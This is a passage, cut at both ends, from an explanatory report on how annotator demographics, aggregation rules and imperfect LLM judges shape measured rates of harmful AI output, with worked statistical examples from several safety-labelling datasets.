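| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| All Latine annotators | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| All men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The index for all men could easily be due to chance. The others are statistically significant when tested individually, but only the index for White men remains significant after a correction for the large number of tests. The pool included only nine White men. They chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", which helps explain why they agreed with one another.

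An alpha of 0.218 means that pairs of White men disagreed about 78% as often as expected by chance. When one member of the pair came from outside the group, the figure was 83%. A pool of only White men would therefore still have most of the disagreement found in a mixed pool.

Country seems to matter too. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of 4,554 English social media comments on a five-point scale. Each comment received ratings from at least three people in each of eight world regions. Ratings from China, Brazil and Egypt differed significantly from the rest. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their index to this data and got 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, all significant after correction for multiple tests. The index was close to 1 for the Indian cultural sphere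 and for the Sinosphere, the region around China.

But agreement was low everywhere. Even among North Americans, alpha was only 0.143, compared with 0.110 between North Americans and everyone else. The participants came from an online survey panel and had to report that they read and wrote English well, so they don't represent their countries' populations.

Annotators could also say that they didn't understand a comment. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa. Many people in the first three regions are native English speakers, so the gap may partly reflect how willing people are to admit confusion. Davani and colleagues dropped these answers before comparing the ratings, so regional differences in the remaining labels may depend a little on who chose to answer.

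### How large are the gaps?

Some of the best estimates of how harm ratings differ between demographic groups come from DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images. Wang and colleagues studied the written comments on these images, and *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents the full dataset. The annotators belong to 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. Each annotator rated about 50 of the 1,000 prompt-image pairs, and each pair received ratings from people in 20 to 30 of the groups. Overall agreement was low, with a reliability of 0.24.

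If we pick a woman and a man at random from the annotators, the probability that the woman gave a higher score for harm to herself than the man did for harm to himself is 0.55, counting a tie as half. If the groups didn't differ, it would be 0.5. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White annotators, with a probability of 0.57. The gap between the youngest and oldest generations was statistically significant but negligible, at 0.503.

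We can translate these probabilities into gaps in a rate by imagining that annotators had only two options, "harmful" and "not harmful". The probability would then be

0.5 + (first group's flag rate − second group's flag rate) ÷ 2

A probability of 0.57 corresponds to a gap of 14 percentage points, such as 40% against 26%, and 0.55 to a gap of 10 points. When Rastogi and colleagues asked about harm to others, the probabilities fell to 0.53 for Black and White annotators (a gap of 6 points) and 0.52 for women and men (4 points). Changing the wording of the question can therefore shrink a demographic gap by more than half.

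The researchers also simulated projects with only five annotators per item. They repeatedly drew five people from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set of scores, and looked for pairs that the group usually flagged and the others passed. For Black, Latine and South Asian annotators, they found 24 to 28 such pairs among the 450 that involved bias, or about 6%. In each category of harm, there were 9 to 14 pairs that women usually flagged and men passed. These counts include only the flags a group adds, so the net effect on a rate would be smaller if the group also passed some pairs that others flagged.

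A higher score doesn't always mean that someone sees more harm. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, point out that some people use only the ends of a scale, while others cluster their answers around a few scores. They propose checking whether an annotator's higher scores go with more severe items, and whether the scores separate severe items from mild ones. If Ana rates every image one point higher than Ben, they rank the images identically and may only be using the scale differently. But if a project counts every image scored 3 or more as harmful, Ana's higher scores will raise the measured rate whether or not she sees more harm.

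Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, compared the influence of annotators with the influence of content. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. They also recorded ten demographic and background traits, such as education and experience of online toxicity, and 21 psychological measures, which they condensed into three factors. They then fitted separate models to see how much of the variance in the ratings each kind of information could explain:

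| Information in the model | Variance explained |
| --- | --- |
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Annotator traits | 2.3% |
| Annotator traits and their combinations | 6.9% |

The prompt features included the harmful actions and effects a prompt might involve, such as self-harm or crime. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men and people with more education gave lower ones. Ethnicity alone wasn't a useful predictor, but it slightly changed how strongly people reacted to some kinds of content, such as harm to children.

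These figures come from separate models, so they can't be added together as shares of one total. The 6.9% may also be too high. The trait models had a separate baseline for each prompt but not for each annotator, which brings back the problem of Ana's strictness. With only 100 people and 24 predictors, some apparent effects of traits may just be the habits of a few individuals. Much of the variation that no model explained may come from personal differences or prompt features that the researchers didn't measure, or from people answering inconsistently.

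### Predicting a person and shifting a pool

Even a reliable difference between groups doesn't tell us what a particular member thinks. Assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each person in it is called the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski and colleagues give the example of white annotators, who may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but this doesn't mean that any given white annotator will.

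They tested how much demographic information helps to predict individual labels, using 111,780 labels from 5,002 of the annotators in Kumar and colleagues' study. Their baseline was a language model with a separate component for each annotator, which learned that person's habits from their existing labels. A second version added a component shared by people of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. A third version also had shared components, but they assigned people to the groups at random.

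The demographic version did no better than the others. For the labels of male annotators, it scored 67.7 out of 100 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight. The version with random groups scored 67.6 and the baseline scored 68.0. For female annotators, the scores were 62.3, 62.4 and 62.2, in the same order. None of the differences was statistically significant for any group.

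*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with larger language models, had a similar result. Training the models on annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of their ratings, while training them on the annotators' own labels improved predictions by a relatively large margin.

This is good evidence that demographic categories are a poor substitute for knowing how a person labels, but weaker evidence that demographics are unrelated to labels, because the baseline in the first study already had about 20 labels from each person. If Ana's labels show that she is strict, learning her age won't add much, even if people of her age tend to be strict. Demographics may be more useful when nothing else is known about an annotator. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025)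 reports that demographics were strongly related to ratings in the data from Kumar and colleagues, especially for age, but only weakly in DICES.

A weak predictor of individual labels can still have a clear effect on a pool's average. Suppose half of a pool belongs to group A, whose members flag 26% of items, and half to group B, whose members flag 40%. The overall rate is 33%. The best guess for any single label is "not harmful" in both groups, and it is right 67% of the time, so knowing the annotator's group doesn't improve the guess. Group membership explains about 2% of the variance in the labels (0.07² ÷ (0.33 × 0.67) = 0.022), close to the figure for annotator traits in PluriHarms.

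The make-up of the pool still affects the rate:

| Share of the pool in group B | Measured rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 26% |
| 25% | 29.5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 36.5% |
| 100% | 40% |

A large pool mostly averages out the differences between strict and lenient individuals, but not the difference between the groups. The rate would move by the full 14 points only if recruitment switched entirely from one group to the other. Increasing group B's share from 50% to 60% would raise the rate by 1.4 points.

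### Which findings hold up in new data?

Several of the results above come from the same few datasets. Homan and colleagues analysed DICES-350, as did Prabhakaran and colleagues. An earlier paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), evidently drew on the same 4,309 participants as D3CODE. Similar findings in these papers are not independent replications.

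Maurer and colleagues ran a broader check by reanalysing four collections of hate speech, toxicity and offensiveness ratings with one method. They gave each annotator and each item a separate baseline, used a statistical technique that pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, and looked at which effects remained.

In two of the collections, with 262 and 1,385 annotators, no annotator characteristic remained a predictor of ratings on its own. An earlier analysis of the smaller collection had found demographic differences, but it had no baseline for each annotator, which Maurer and colleagues suggest may explain the discrepancy. Some combinations of factors did remain predictors. In the smaller collection, hateful words influenced the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In the larger one, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while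 older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

They used D3CODE to test how well such findings carry over to new people. They split its annotators at random into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, even though the comments and instructions were the same. One that did was how much a person values protecting others from harm, which is a moral value rather than a demographic category. For the data from Kumar and colleagues, they compared three subsets with different people and different comments. The only individual characteristics that mattered in all three were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. It isn't surprising that these opinions predict how toxic the annotator finds the comment.

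The reanalysis also found an effect that was probably spurious. Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to comments with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters. The researchers found that Hindu annotators had happened to receive a larger share of these comments and had tended to rate them as not hateful. When groups label different items, the effect of the items can be mistaken for an effect of who the annotators are.

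These results are a reason to distrust any single demographic effect, particularly one from a small group, but they don't show that most effects are zero. The method is conservative, as Maurer and colleagues acknowledge, and can discard a real effect that is estimated imprecisely. An effect may also appear in only one half of the annotators because each half has fewer people.

### From disputed items to ordinary traffic

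The researchers who built these datasets wanted to study disagreement, so they chose content that was likely to cause it. The conversations in DICES come from users who were trying to provoke the chatbot, and half of those in DICES-350 had an earlier "unsafe" label. For DIVE, the researchers started with images that people had submitted as unsafe and favoured those on which six earlier judgements were evenly split. Half of the comments in D3CODE had earlier toxicity scores centred on the middle of the scale. For PluriHarms, the researchers aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of 11 levels of harm.

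The low agreement in these datasets therefore doesn't describe ordinary traffic, where most content is harmless and most people would label it that way. Gaps between groups are also likely to be smaller there in percentage points. Suppose 1% of views are of disputed content, which group A flags 26% of the time and group B 40% of the time, and neither group flags anything else. Across all views, they flag 0.26% and 0.40%. The gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to 0.14, but group B's rate is still about 54% higher than group A's. Estimating the gap in ordinary traffic would require a random sample of views or conversations, with enough annotators from each group to compare their labels.

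## Whose labels should count, and how does combining them change the rate?

Several annotators usually label each exposure. When they disagree, a project needs an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote, to combine their labels into one label or score before it can calculate a harmful exposure rate. With the same labels, one common rule can give a rate ten times as high as another.

### One set of labels, four rates

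Suppose ten annotators label 1,000 exposures. They all pass 900 of them, and between two and ten people flag each of the others:

| Annotators who flag the exposure | Flag share | Exposures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 900 |
| 2 | 20% | 40 |
| 4 | 40% | 30 |
| 6 | 60% | 20 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 |

If the project requires unanimity, only the last 10 exposures count as harmful and the rate is 1.0%. A majority vote adds the 20 exposures with six flags, which raises the rate to 3.0%. If one flag is enough, all 100 count and the rate is 10.0%.

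The project could also skip the yes-or-no decision, score each exposure by its flag share and average the scores:

(40 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.6 + 10 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 42 ÷ 1,000 = 4.2%

This mean flag share is also the rate to expect if a single annotator, picked at random each time, labels each exposure. A project that moves from one label per exposure to a majority vote of ten should therefore expect its rate to drop from 4.2% to 3.0%, although nobody has changed their mind and the platform is no safer. These are the expected rates for panels drawn at random from the ten annotators:

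| Annotators per exposure | All must flag | Majority | Any flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 10.0% |

An any-flag rate means little unless we know how many people had the chance to flag each exposure.

Gaps this wide also occur in practice. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), a test of AI agents that work across a user's online services, one model's harmful rate was 50.0% when a flag from either of two language-model judges was enough to count a scenario as harmful, and 19.6% when both had to flag it.

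The measured rate also depends on which label a single vote can trigger. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a safety patch for fine-tuned models, compares five rules for combining the votes of three language-model judges. One rule gave a response the desirable label, such as refusal of a harmful request, if any judge chose it. That rule made the patch look more effective than a majority vote did, and the paper's headline results use the majority vote.

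### The rate curve

Unanimity, majority vote and the any-flag rule all compare the flag share with a threshold. Instead of choosing one threshold, we can calculate the rate for all of them. Let R(t) be the share of exposures whose flag share is at least t. The rate curve is the graph of R(t) for every t from just above 0 to 1. For the 1,000 exposures, it has four steps:

| Threshold t | R(t) |
| --- | --- |
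| Above 0, up to 0.2 | 10% |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 6% |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 3% |
| Above 0.6, up to 1 | 1% |

The any-flag rate is at the left end of the curve, the unanimous rate is at the right end, and the majority rate is just past the middle. The area under the curve is the width of each step times its height:

0.2 × 10% + 0.2 × 6% + 0.2 × 3% + 0.4 × 1% = 4.2%

This equals the mean flag share, and it always will. An exposure with a flag share of 0.6 counts towards R(t) at every threshold up to 0.6 and at none above it. It therefore adds a strip to the area that is 0.6 wide and 1/1,000 high. All the strips together have an area equal to the sum of the flag shares divided by the number of exposures. For N exposures with flag shares s₁ to s_N:

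∫₀¹ R(t) dt = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ N

Very different curves can have the same area under them. If all ten annotators flagged the same 42 exposures and passed the rest, the curve would be flat at 4.2%. If two annotators flagged each of 210 exposures, the curve would start at 21% and drop to zero beyond a threshold of 0.2. The mean flag share is 4.2% in both cases, but the majority rate is 4.2% in the first and zero in the second.

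The curve doesn't show who flagged each exposure. The 30 exposures with four flags look the same whether a different four people objected each time or the same four objected to all 30.

### What a majority vote is good for

Dataset builders define a majority vote in different ways. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) counts a label as the majority choice if at least half of the annotators pick it, while others require more than half. The difference matters only for ties, which a person sometimes resolves.

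Majority voting works well when most annotators have similarly high accuracy, according to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023). If three people each label an item correctly 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). Adding more annotators like these would bring the figure closer to 100%.

The same arithmetic works against a minority even when nobody is mistaken. Suppose 40% of people find a certain joke harmful. A random panel of three will label it harmful by majority vote 35% of the time, and a random panel of 101 only about 2% of the time. The larger panel more reliably shows what most people think, but its label almost never reflects the 40% who object.

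*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that majority votes silence minority perspectives in this way and that high agreement scores require eliminating divergent annotators or labels. The second claim is too strong, because Röttger and colleagues used detailed guidelines to raise agreement to a kappa of 0.78 without removing any annotators.

More elaborate rules don't necessarily solve the problem. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant examined aggregation methods on safety labels from demographically diverse annotators. They found that existing methods failed to remove contradictions among the labels and erased differences between intersectional groups. They suggest using welfare measures from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions, because these measures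 can show when an aggregation rule disadvantages a minority.

### Adjudicating the disputed items

Adjudication sends disputed items to another person, who picks the final label. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) used it when measuring how often language models harm disabled people, for example by telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check an egg. They ran 175 prompts on three models, which produced 525 responses. Four annotators with lived experience of disability labelled the responses, with two assigned to each.

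The two annotators agreed on 382 responses and called 67 of those harmful, a rate of 17.5%. A fifth person then settled the other 143 and called 57 of them harmful, which brought the total to 124 out of 525, or 23.6%.

This rise doesn't show that the adjudicator was strict. The lower figure leaves the disputed responses out of the calculation altogether, although exactly one of two annotators had flagged each of them. Here is what the rate would be under other ways of handling them:

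| Treatment of the 143 disputed responses | Harmful responses | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count none as harmful | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| Use the adjudicator's labels | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| Count each as half | 138.5 of 525 | 26.4% |
| Count all as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

The adjudicator's labels give a lower rate than the mean flag share does. The adjudicator had experience in red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) but no experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the type of harm. Kim and colleagues conclude that lived experience catches harms that standard evaluation misses. That may be right, but the difference in labels alone doesn't show that the adjudicator was mistaken. With only one adjudicator, we can't tell how much the 23.6% depends on that person,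 and Kim and colleagues recommend using several in future.

### Experts against the crowd

Other projects treat expert labels as correct from the start. DICES-350, the set of provocative chatbot conversations with labels from 104 people, also has a label from a trust and safety expert for each conversation, which five other experts verified. Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, give the full breakdown:

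| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% | 76% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% | 24% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The rate is 50% with expert labels and 24% with the crowd's majority vote. Part of this 26-percentage-point gap comes from using a majority vote. About 33% of the crowd's individual labels were "unsafe", so averaging those labels would give a rate 9 points higher than the vote does.

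A sample chosen to be half unsafe can't show that experts are stricter than the public. When the experts said "unsafe", the crowd's majority agreed 40% of the time (20 ÷ 50), and when the experts said "safe", the majority still said "unsafe" 8% of the time (4 ÷ 50). Suppose these proportions held in a sample where experts called only 5% of conversations unsafe. The crowd's rate would then be 0.4 × 5% + 0.08 × 95% = 9.6%, nearly twice the experts' rate. Ordinary conversations are milder than those in DICES, so the 8% would probably shrink, but it is uncertain which group's rate would be higher.

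DICES provides good evidence that experts and the crowd object to different conversations. The chance-corrected agreement between them was only 0.20. No age, gender or ethnic group in the crowd scored above 0.23 against the experts, so recruiting a different mix of these groups would hardly have raised agreement. Experts cited bias about inherited attributes, such as race, about twice as often as the crowd did. Experts and the crowd cited violations of specific company guidelines at similar rates, but they tended to cite them for different conversations.

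### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates even when nobody knows the correct answers. They developed the method for medical records, and researchers now use it on many kinds of labels.

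The model assumes that each item has one true label and that each annotator has their own error rates. For harm labels, these are a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR), as for a judge. The calculation starts with a rough guess about each item, such as its flag share. It uses these guesses to estimate each annotator's TPR and FPR and the overall share of harmful items. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The average of the final probabilities is the harmful exposure rate.

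To update an item, the method starts with the odds that any item is harmful. It multiplies them by TPR ÷ FPR for each annotator who flagged the item and by (1 − TPR) ÷ (1 − FPR) for each annotator who didn't. Suppose 5% of items are harmful. Ana has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, while Ben and Carla each have a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 10%. If Ana flags an item and the other two pass it, the odds are

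(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 90 × 0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 1.5

so the item is harmful with a probability of about 59%, although Ana lost the vote two to one.

This is a sensible way to handle errors, but it can go badly wrong when annotators have different views of harm, because the model treats every disagreement as an error. Suppose ten annotators label another 1,000 exposures. All ten flag 50 and pass 900, and the same few annotators flag the remaining 50. If three people flag those 50, the labels fit the model best when the exposures are harmless and the three flagged them by mistake, so the rate is 5%. If four people flag them, the labels fit best when the exposures are harmful and the other six annotators miss half of the harmful exposures, so the rate is 10%.

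One extra person in the group doubles the rate, and a minority of four prevails over a majority of six. This happens because the model treats people's errors as independent, and four people would rarely make the same 50 mistakes by coincidence. Neither result allows for the simplest explanation, that the annotators hold two different views of harm.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which examines the human ratings used to train language models, found that annotators who judged harm more consistently also tended to rate content as more harmful. Replacing the full pool's majority vote with that of the more consistent annotators changed the label for 17 prompts, while using only the less consistent annotators changed it for 11. In data like these, giving more weight to consistent annotators also shifts the standard of harm, even if unintentionally.

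### Choosing a jury

Jury learning makes that choice of people explicit. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues' 17,280 annotators to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment from 0 to 4. The user then specifies the makeup of a jury, usually of twelve people, such as six women and six men, or four Black jurors. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. It classifies the comment as toxic if the median is at least 1, which means "slightly toxic". It also shows how many of the juries would have decided the other way.

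The user can make the jury's composition depend on the content, for example by giving women more seats for comments about women's issues. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision.

The predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction per comment. For Black annotators, the error dropped from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only annotators' demographic groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individual annotators.

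Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse 16 of the designs. These gave non-White jurors nearly three times their share in the original data. On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's, and these tended to be about the comments that annotators had disagreed on most.

When 13.6% of decisions change, a harmful exposure rate could move by as much as 13.6 points, if every change goes in the same direction, or not at all, if the changes balance out. The moderators' choices weren't the only cause of the changes. The jury model predicted even the existing annotators' average rating more accurately than the standard classifier did, so some decisions would probably have changed with a jury that mirrored the original pool.

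Gordon and colleagues warn that a practitioner could leave out a relevant group, and that a platform could use a jury to avoid taking responsibility for its decisions. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries. For a harmful exposure rate, publication may not be enough, since a company could try out many juries and publish the one that gives the lowest rate. Fixing the composition before anyone calculates the rate would be safer. The jurors also never see the comment, so if the model's prediction of a group's reaction is wrong, the group has no way to correct it.

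### A written policy applied by experts

Every aggregation rule gives some people's judgement priority over others'. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about several rules, including weighting people by population, weighting groups equally and doing the best for the worst-off group. It argues that predictive accuracy isn't enough to justify the choice of rule in high-stakes settings. We therefore also need to ask whose judgement of harm deserves priority. The main candidates are experts applying a policy, users and the people whom the content targets.

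Users can read a written policy in advance and contest a decision that departs from it, and different annotators can apply it in much the same way. Wang and colleagues add that policies may rest on sensitive information or company history that crowd workers don't have.

The most serious objection is that the company being measured usually writes the policy. It can lower its rate by narrowing the definition of harm, and even perfectly accurate expert labels would not reveal this. A policy can also be too broad. In one DICES conversation, a user chats happily about setting off fireworks for the Fourth of July. The experts labelled it unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. They may have applied the policy correctly, but few people would call the conversation harmful.

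Defenders of the policy standard can reply that a rate of rule-breaking is still worth knowing if the rules are public and stay the same between reports. Outsiders can then criticise the rules separately from the measurement.

That reply supports claims about compliance but not about harm. To make claims about harm, a company could ask users, or members of targeted groups, to label a random sample of the exposures its experts passed.

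### Asking the users

To learn how often people encounter content they find harmful, it seems natural to ask them. With a representative sample of users, the mean flag share estimates the chance that a random user would call a random exposure harmful. The estimate does not depend on the company's own definition of harm.

The main worry is that a majority will outvote the people who are harmed. Muhumuza and colleagues cite Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who argue that a majority vote may be systematically wrong when the group a statement targets is a minority of the annotators. In the example with 1,000 exposures, suppose the 30 exposures with four flags all mock disabled people, and the four people who flag them are the only disabled annotators. The majority vote counts none of these 30 as harmful, and counting them would double the rate from 3.0% to 6.0%.

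Averaging the labels helps, because the 30 exposures then contribute 30 × 0.4 = 12 harmful exposures to the total of 42. But it helps small groups very little. If a group makes up 2% of users, and every member but no one outside the group would flag 100 of 1,000 exposures, those exposures add only 0.2 percentage points to the mean flag share.

One answer is to average over the people who saw each item instead of over all users. If messages abusing a group go mostly to its members, most viewers will object and the rate will reflect that. This works well for harassment, but not for content that spreads contempt for a group among everyone else, because most viewers may see nothing wrong with it.

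Users also can't judge every kind of harm. Most people don't know whether instructions for making a poison would work, or whether a plausible health claim is false. Experts should label those exposures even in a project that otherwise relies on users.

### Giving targeted people the decision

The people targeted by harmful content often understand it better than anyone else, and they bear the consequences. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Patton and colleagues in which community members spotted gang-related items in Twitter images that social work graduate students missed, even though the students had special training on gangs.

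It's less clear what to do when members of the group disagree. In DisaBench, the average kappa between annotators was 0.31, and it was only 0.09 for responses that might express pity. If one member's flag is enough to count an exposure as harmful, mistakes add up quickly. If ten annotators each mistakenly flag 1% of harmless exposures, independently of one another, 9.6% of harmless exposures will get at least one flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Where real harm is rare, mistakes would make up most of the measured rate.

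The obvious remedy is to let the group decide instead of each member, for instance by counting an exposure when most of the targeted annotators flag it. In the example, the four disabled annotators would get all 30 exposures counted, but one of them alone couldn't. A single flag could still send an exposure to review without adding to the rate. Relying on the targeted group's labels doesn't always produce a higher rate, since *ModelCitizens* found that outsiders rated some content as more toxic than members of the targeted group did.

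Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, offer a more general way to protect minorities without giving everyone a veto. They point out that a threshold can't distinguish scattered objections from those of a cohesive group, and let a group block options in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if every member disapproves of it and the share of options that they all rank above it exceeds 1 minus the group's share of the population.

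Suppose ten people rank four possible chatbot responses, and three of them disapprove of response D and rank it last. Those three can block D because the share of responses they all prefer to it (3/4, or 0.75) is greater than the share of people outside their group (1 − 0.3 = 0.7). Two people couldn't block it, because the share outside their group would be 0.8.

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on several datasets, including 319 sets of four AI responses that annotators had ranked and could flag as unacceptable. In 50 of the sets, a majority threshold accepted at least one response that a minority could have blocked under the proportional rule. But in 52 sets, the proportional rule accepted a response that fewer than half of the annotators approved of. A combined rule, which compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who approve, avoided both problems.

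This convincingly answers the worry about individual vetoes, but only partly answers the one about majorities. With four options, a group must make up more than a quarter of the population to block anything under the proportional rule, so the group that makes up 2% of users still couldn't block anything. Protecting a group that small requires counting the votes within the group. The method also needs rankings, while most harm datasets contain only flags.

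Muhumuza and colleagues warn that labelling harms targeted people psychologically when it repeatedly exposes them to slurs and threats against their own community. They say projects should at least pay these annotators properly, let them opt in after clear warnings and provide mental health support. For DisaBench, Kim and colleagues limited labelling sessions to 60 to 90 minutes and let annotators hand over categories they found distressing.

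## What happens when a machine does the labelling?

A machine judge can label millions of exposures cheaply, and it spares people from having to read slurs and threats. But a single judge applies the same habits to every exposure, whereas in a pool of annotators the habits of strict and lenient people partly cancel out. If the judge tends to flag refusals that mention bombs as harmful, it will do so throughout the sample, and all of those mistakes will count towards the harmful exposure rate.

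### From a judge's errors to the reported rate

The reported rate depends on the judge's true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of harmful exposures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmless exposures it flags. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 responses, of which 100 (1%) are harmful, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. It flags 90 of the harmful responses and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so the reported rate is 288 ÷ 10,000, or 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

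The same count works for any true rate α. Out of N exposures, the judge flags TPR × αN harmful ones and FPR × (1 − α)N harmless ones. Dividing the total by N gives the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Now suppose a new safeguard halves the true rate to 0.5%. The judge flags 45 harmful responses and 199 harmless ones, so the reported rate falls only to 2.4%. Harm has dropped by half, but anyone comparing the two reports would see a drop of about 15%. Rearranging the formula explains the difference:

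observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

This judge would flag 2% of responses even if none were harmful, and the safeguard can only reduce the part of the measured rate above 2%. The measured drop in percentage points is nearly right (0.44 instead of 0.5), but the percentage reduction, which a company is more likely to advertise, is badly wrong.

The bias changes direction when harm is common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true rate at which this happens. In the notation used here, that rate is FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR), or about 17% for this judge. The judge reports too much harm below that rate and too little above it. It could therefore report nearly three times the true rate in ordinary traffic, but an attack success rate of 55% when the true one is 60%.

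### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for α gives (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR), the correction that Dobi and colleagues describe for Pinterest. It is usually called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it turns 2.88% back into 1% and 2.44% back into 0.5%.

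A project has to estimate a judge's TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a collection of exposures that both people and the judge have labelled. The correction divides any error by TPR − FPR, a measure of the judge's quality called Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags harmful and harmless exposures equally often has a J of 0. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the correction on judges that graded exam answers. For one model's biology answers, a judge had a J of only 0.09, so the correction magnified errors more than tenfold. The interval for the model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

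When harm is rare, the corrected rate can be imprecise even if J is high. Suppose the calibration set includes 500 harmless responses and the judge flags ten of them, giving an estimated FPR of 2%. The 95% interval for the FPR is about ±1.2 percentage points. The correction widens this to ±1.4 points around a rate of 1%, however many responses the judge labels. The measured rate can also fall below the estimated FPR by chance, which makes the corrected rate negative.

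Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when human labels are better used to calibrate a judge than to estimate the rate directly. The judge in the example doesn't meet it. For the same number of human labels, the corrected rate would have more than twice the variance of a rate estimated from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on data in which people had picked the better of two chatbot answers. None met the condition, although stronger models came closer.

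Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's rate by having people label a random sample of the exposures that the judge has labelled. The correction is the difference between their rate and the judge's rate on that sample. Suppose the judge flags 2.88% of 100,000 responses. People label a random 2,000 of the 100,000 and find 20 harmful (1.0%), while the judge flagged 58 of the same 2,000 (2.9%). The judge's rate is 1.9 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected rate for all the responses is 2.88% − 1.9%, or 0.98%.

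We can write this in a more general form:

corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on everything − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. A refinement called PPI++ uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. By the approximation Fiedler gives, this λ is about 0.31 for the judge in the example, because most of its flags are false alarms. λ is smaller for a worse judge, so the estimate relies more on the human labels instead of becoming unstable. The Rogan–Gladen correction also fits this form, with λ equal to 1 ÷ J, if it is calibrated on the same random sample. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no labels.

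The two methods depend on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that represents the exposures being measured, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the rate of harm differs between the two. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the rates to differ but assumes that the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both. This assumption can fail when a project calibrates a judge on one model and uses it on another, and Fiedler found cases where the resulting error reversed a comparison between two models.

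### The reference labels behind the correction

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues say so in a footnote, where they assume that people don't disagree or that a fixed procedure has already settled their disagreements. Settling disagreements about harm is often the difficult part.

Suppose three people labelled each of the 2,000 sampled responses, and the 20 harmful ones were those that at least two of them flagged. The project could have used a different aggregation rule:

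| Rule for the reference labels | Harmful in the sample | Corrected rate |
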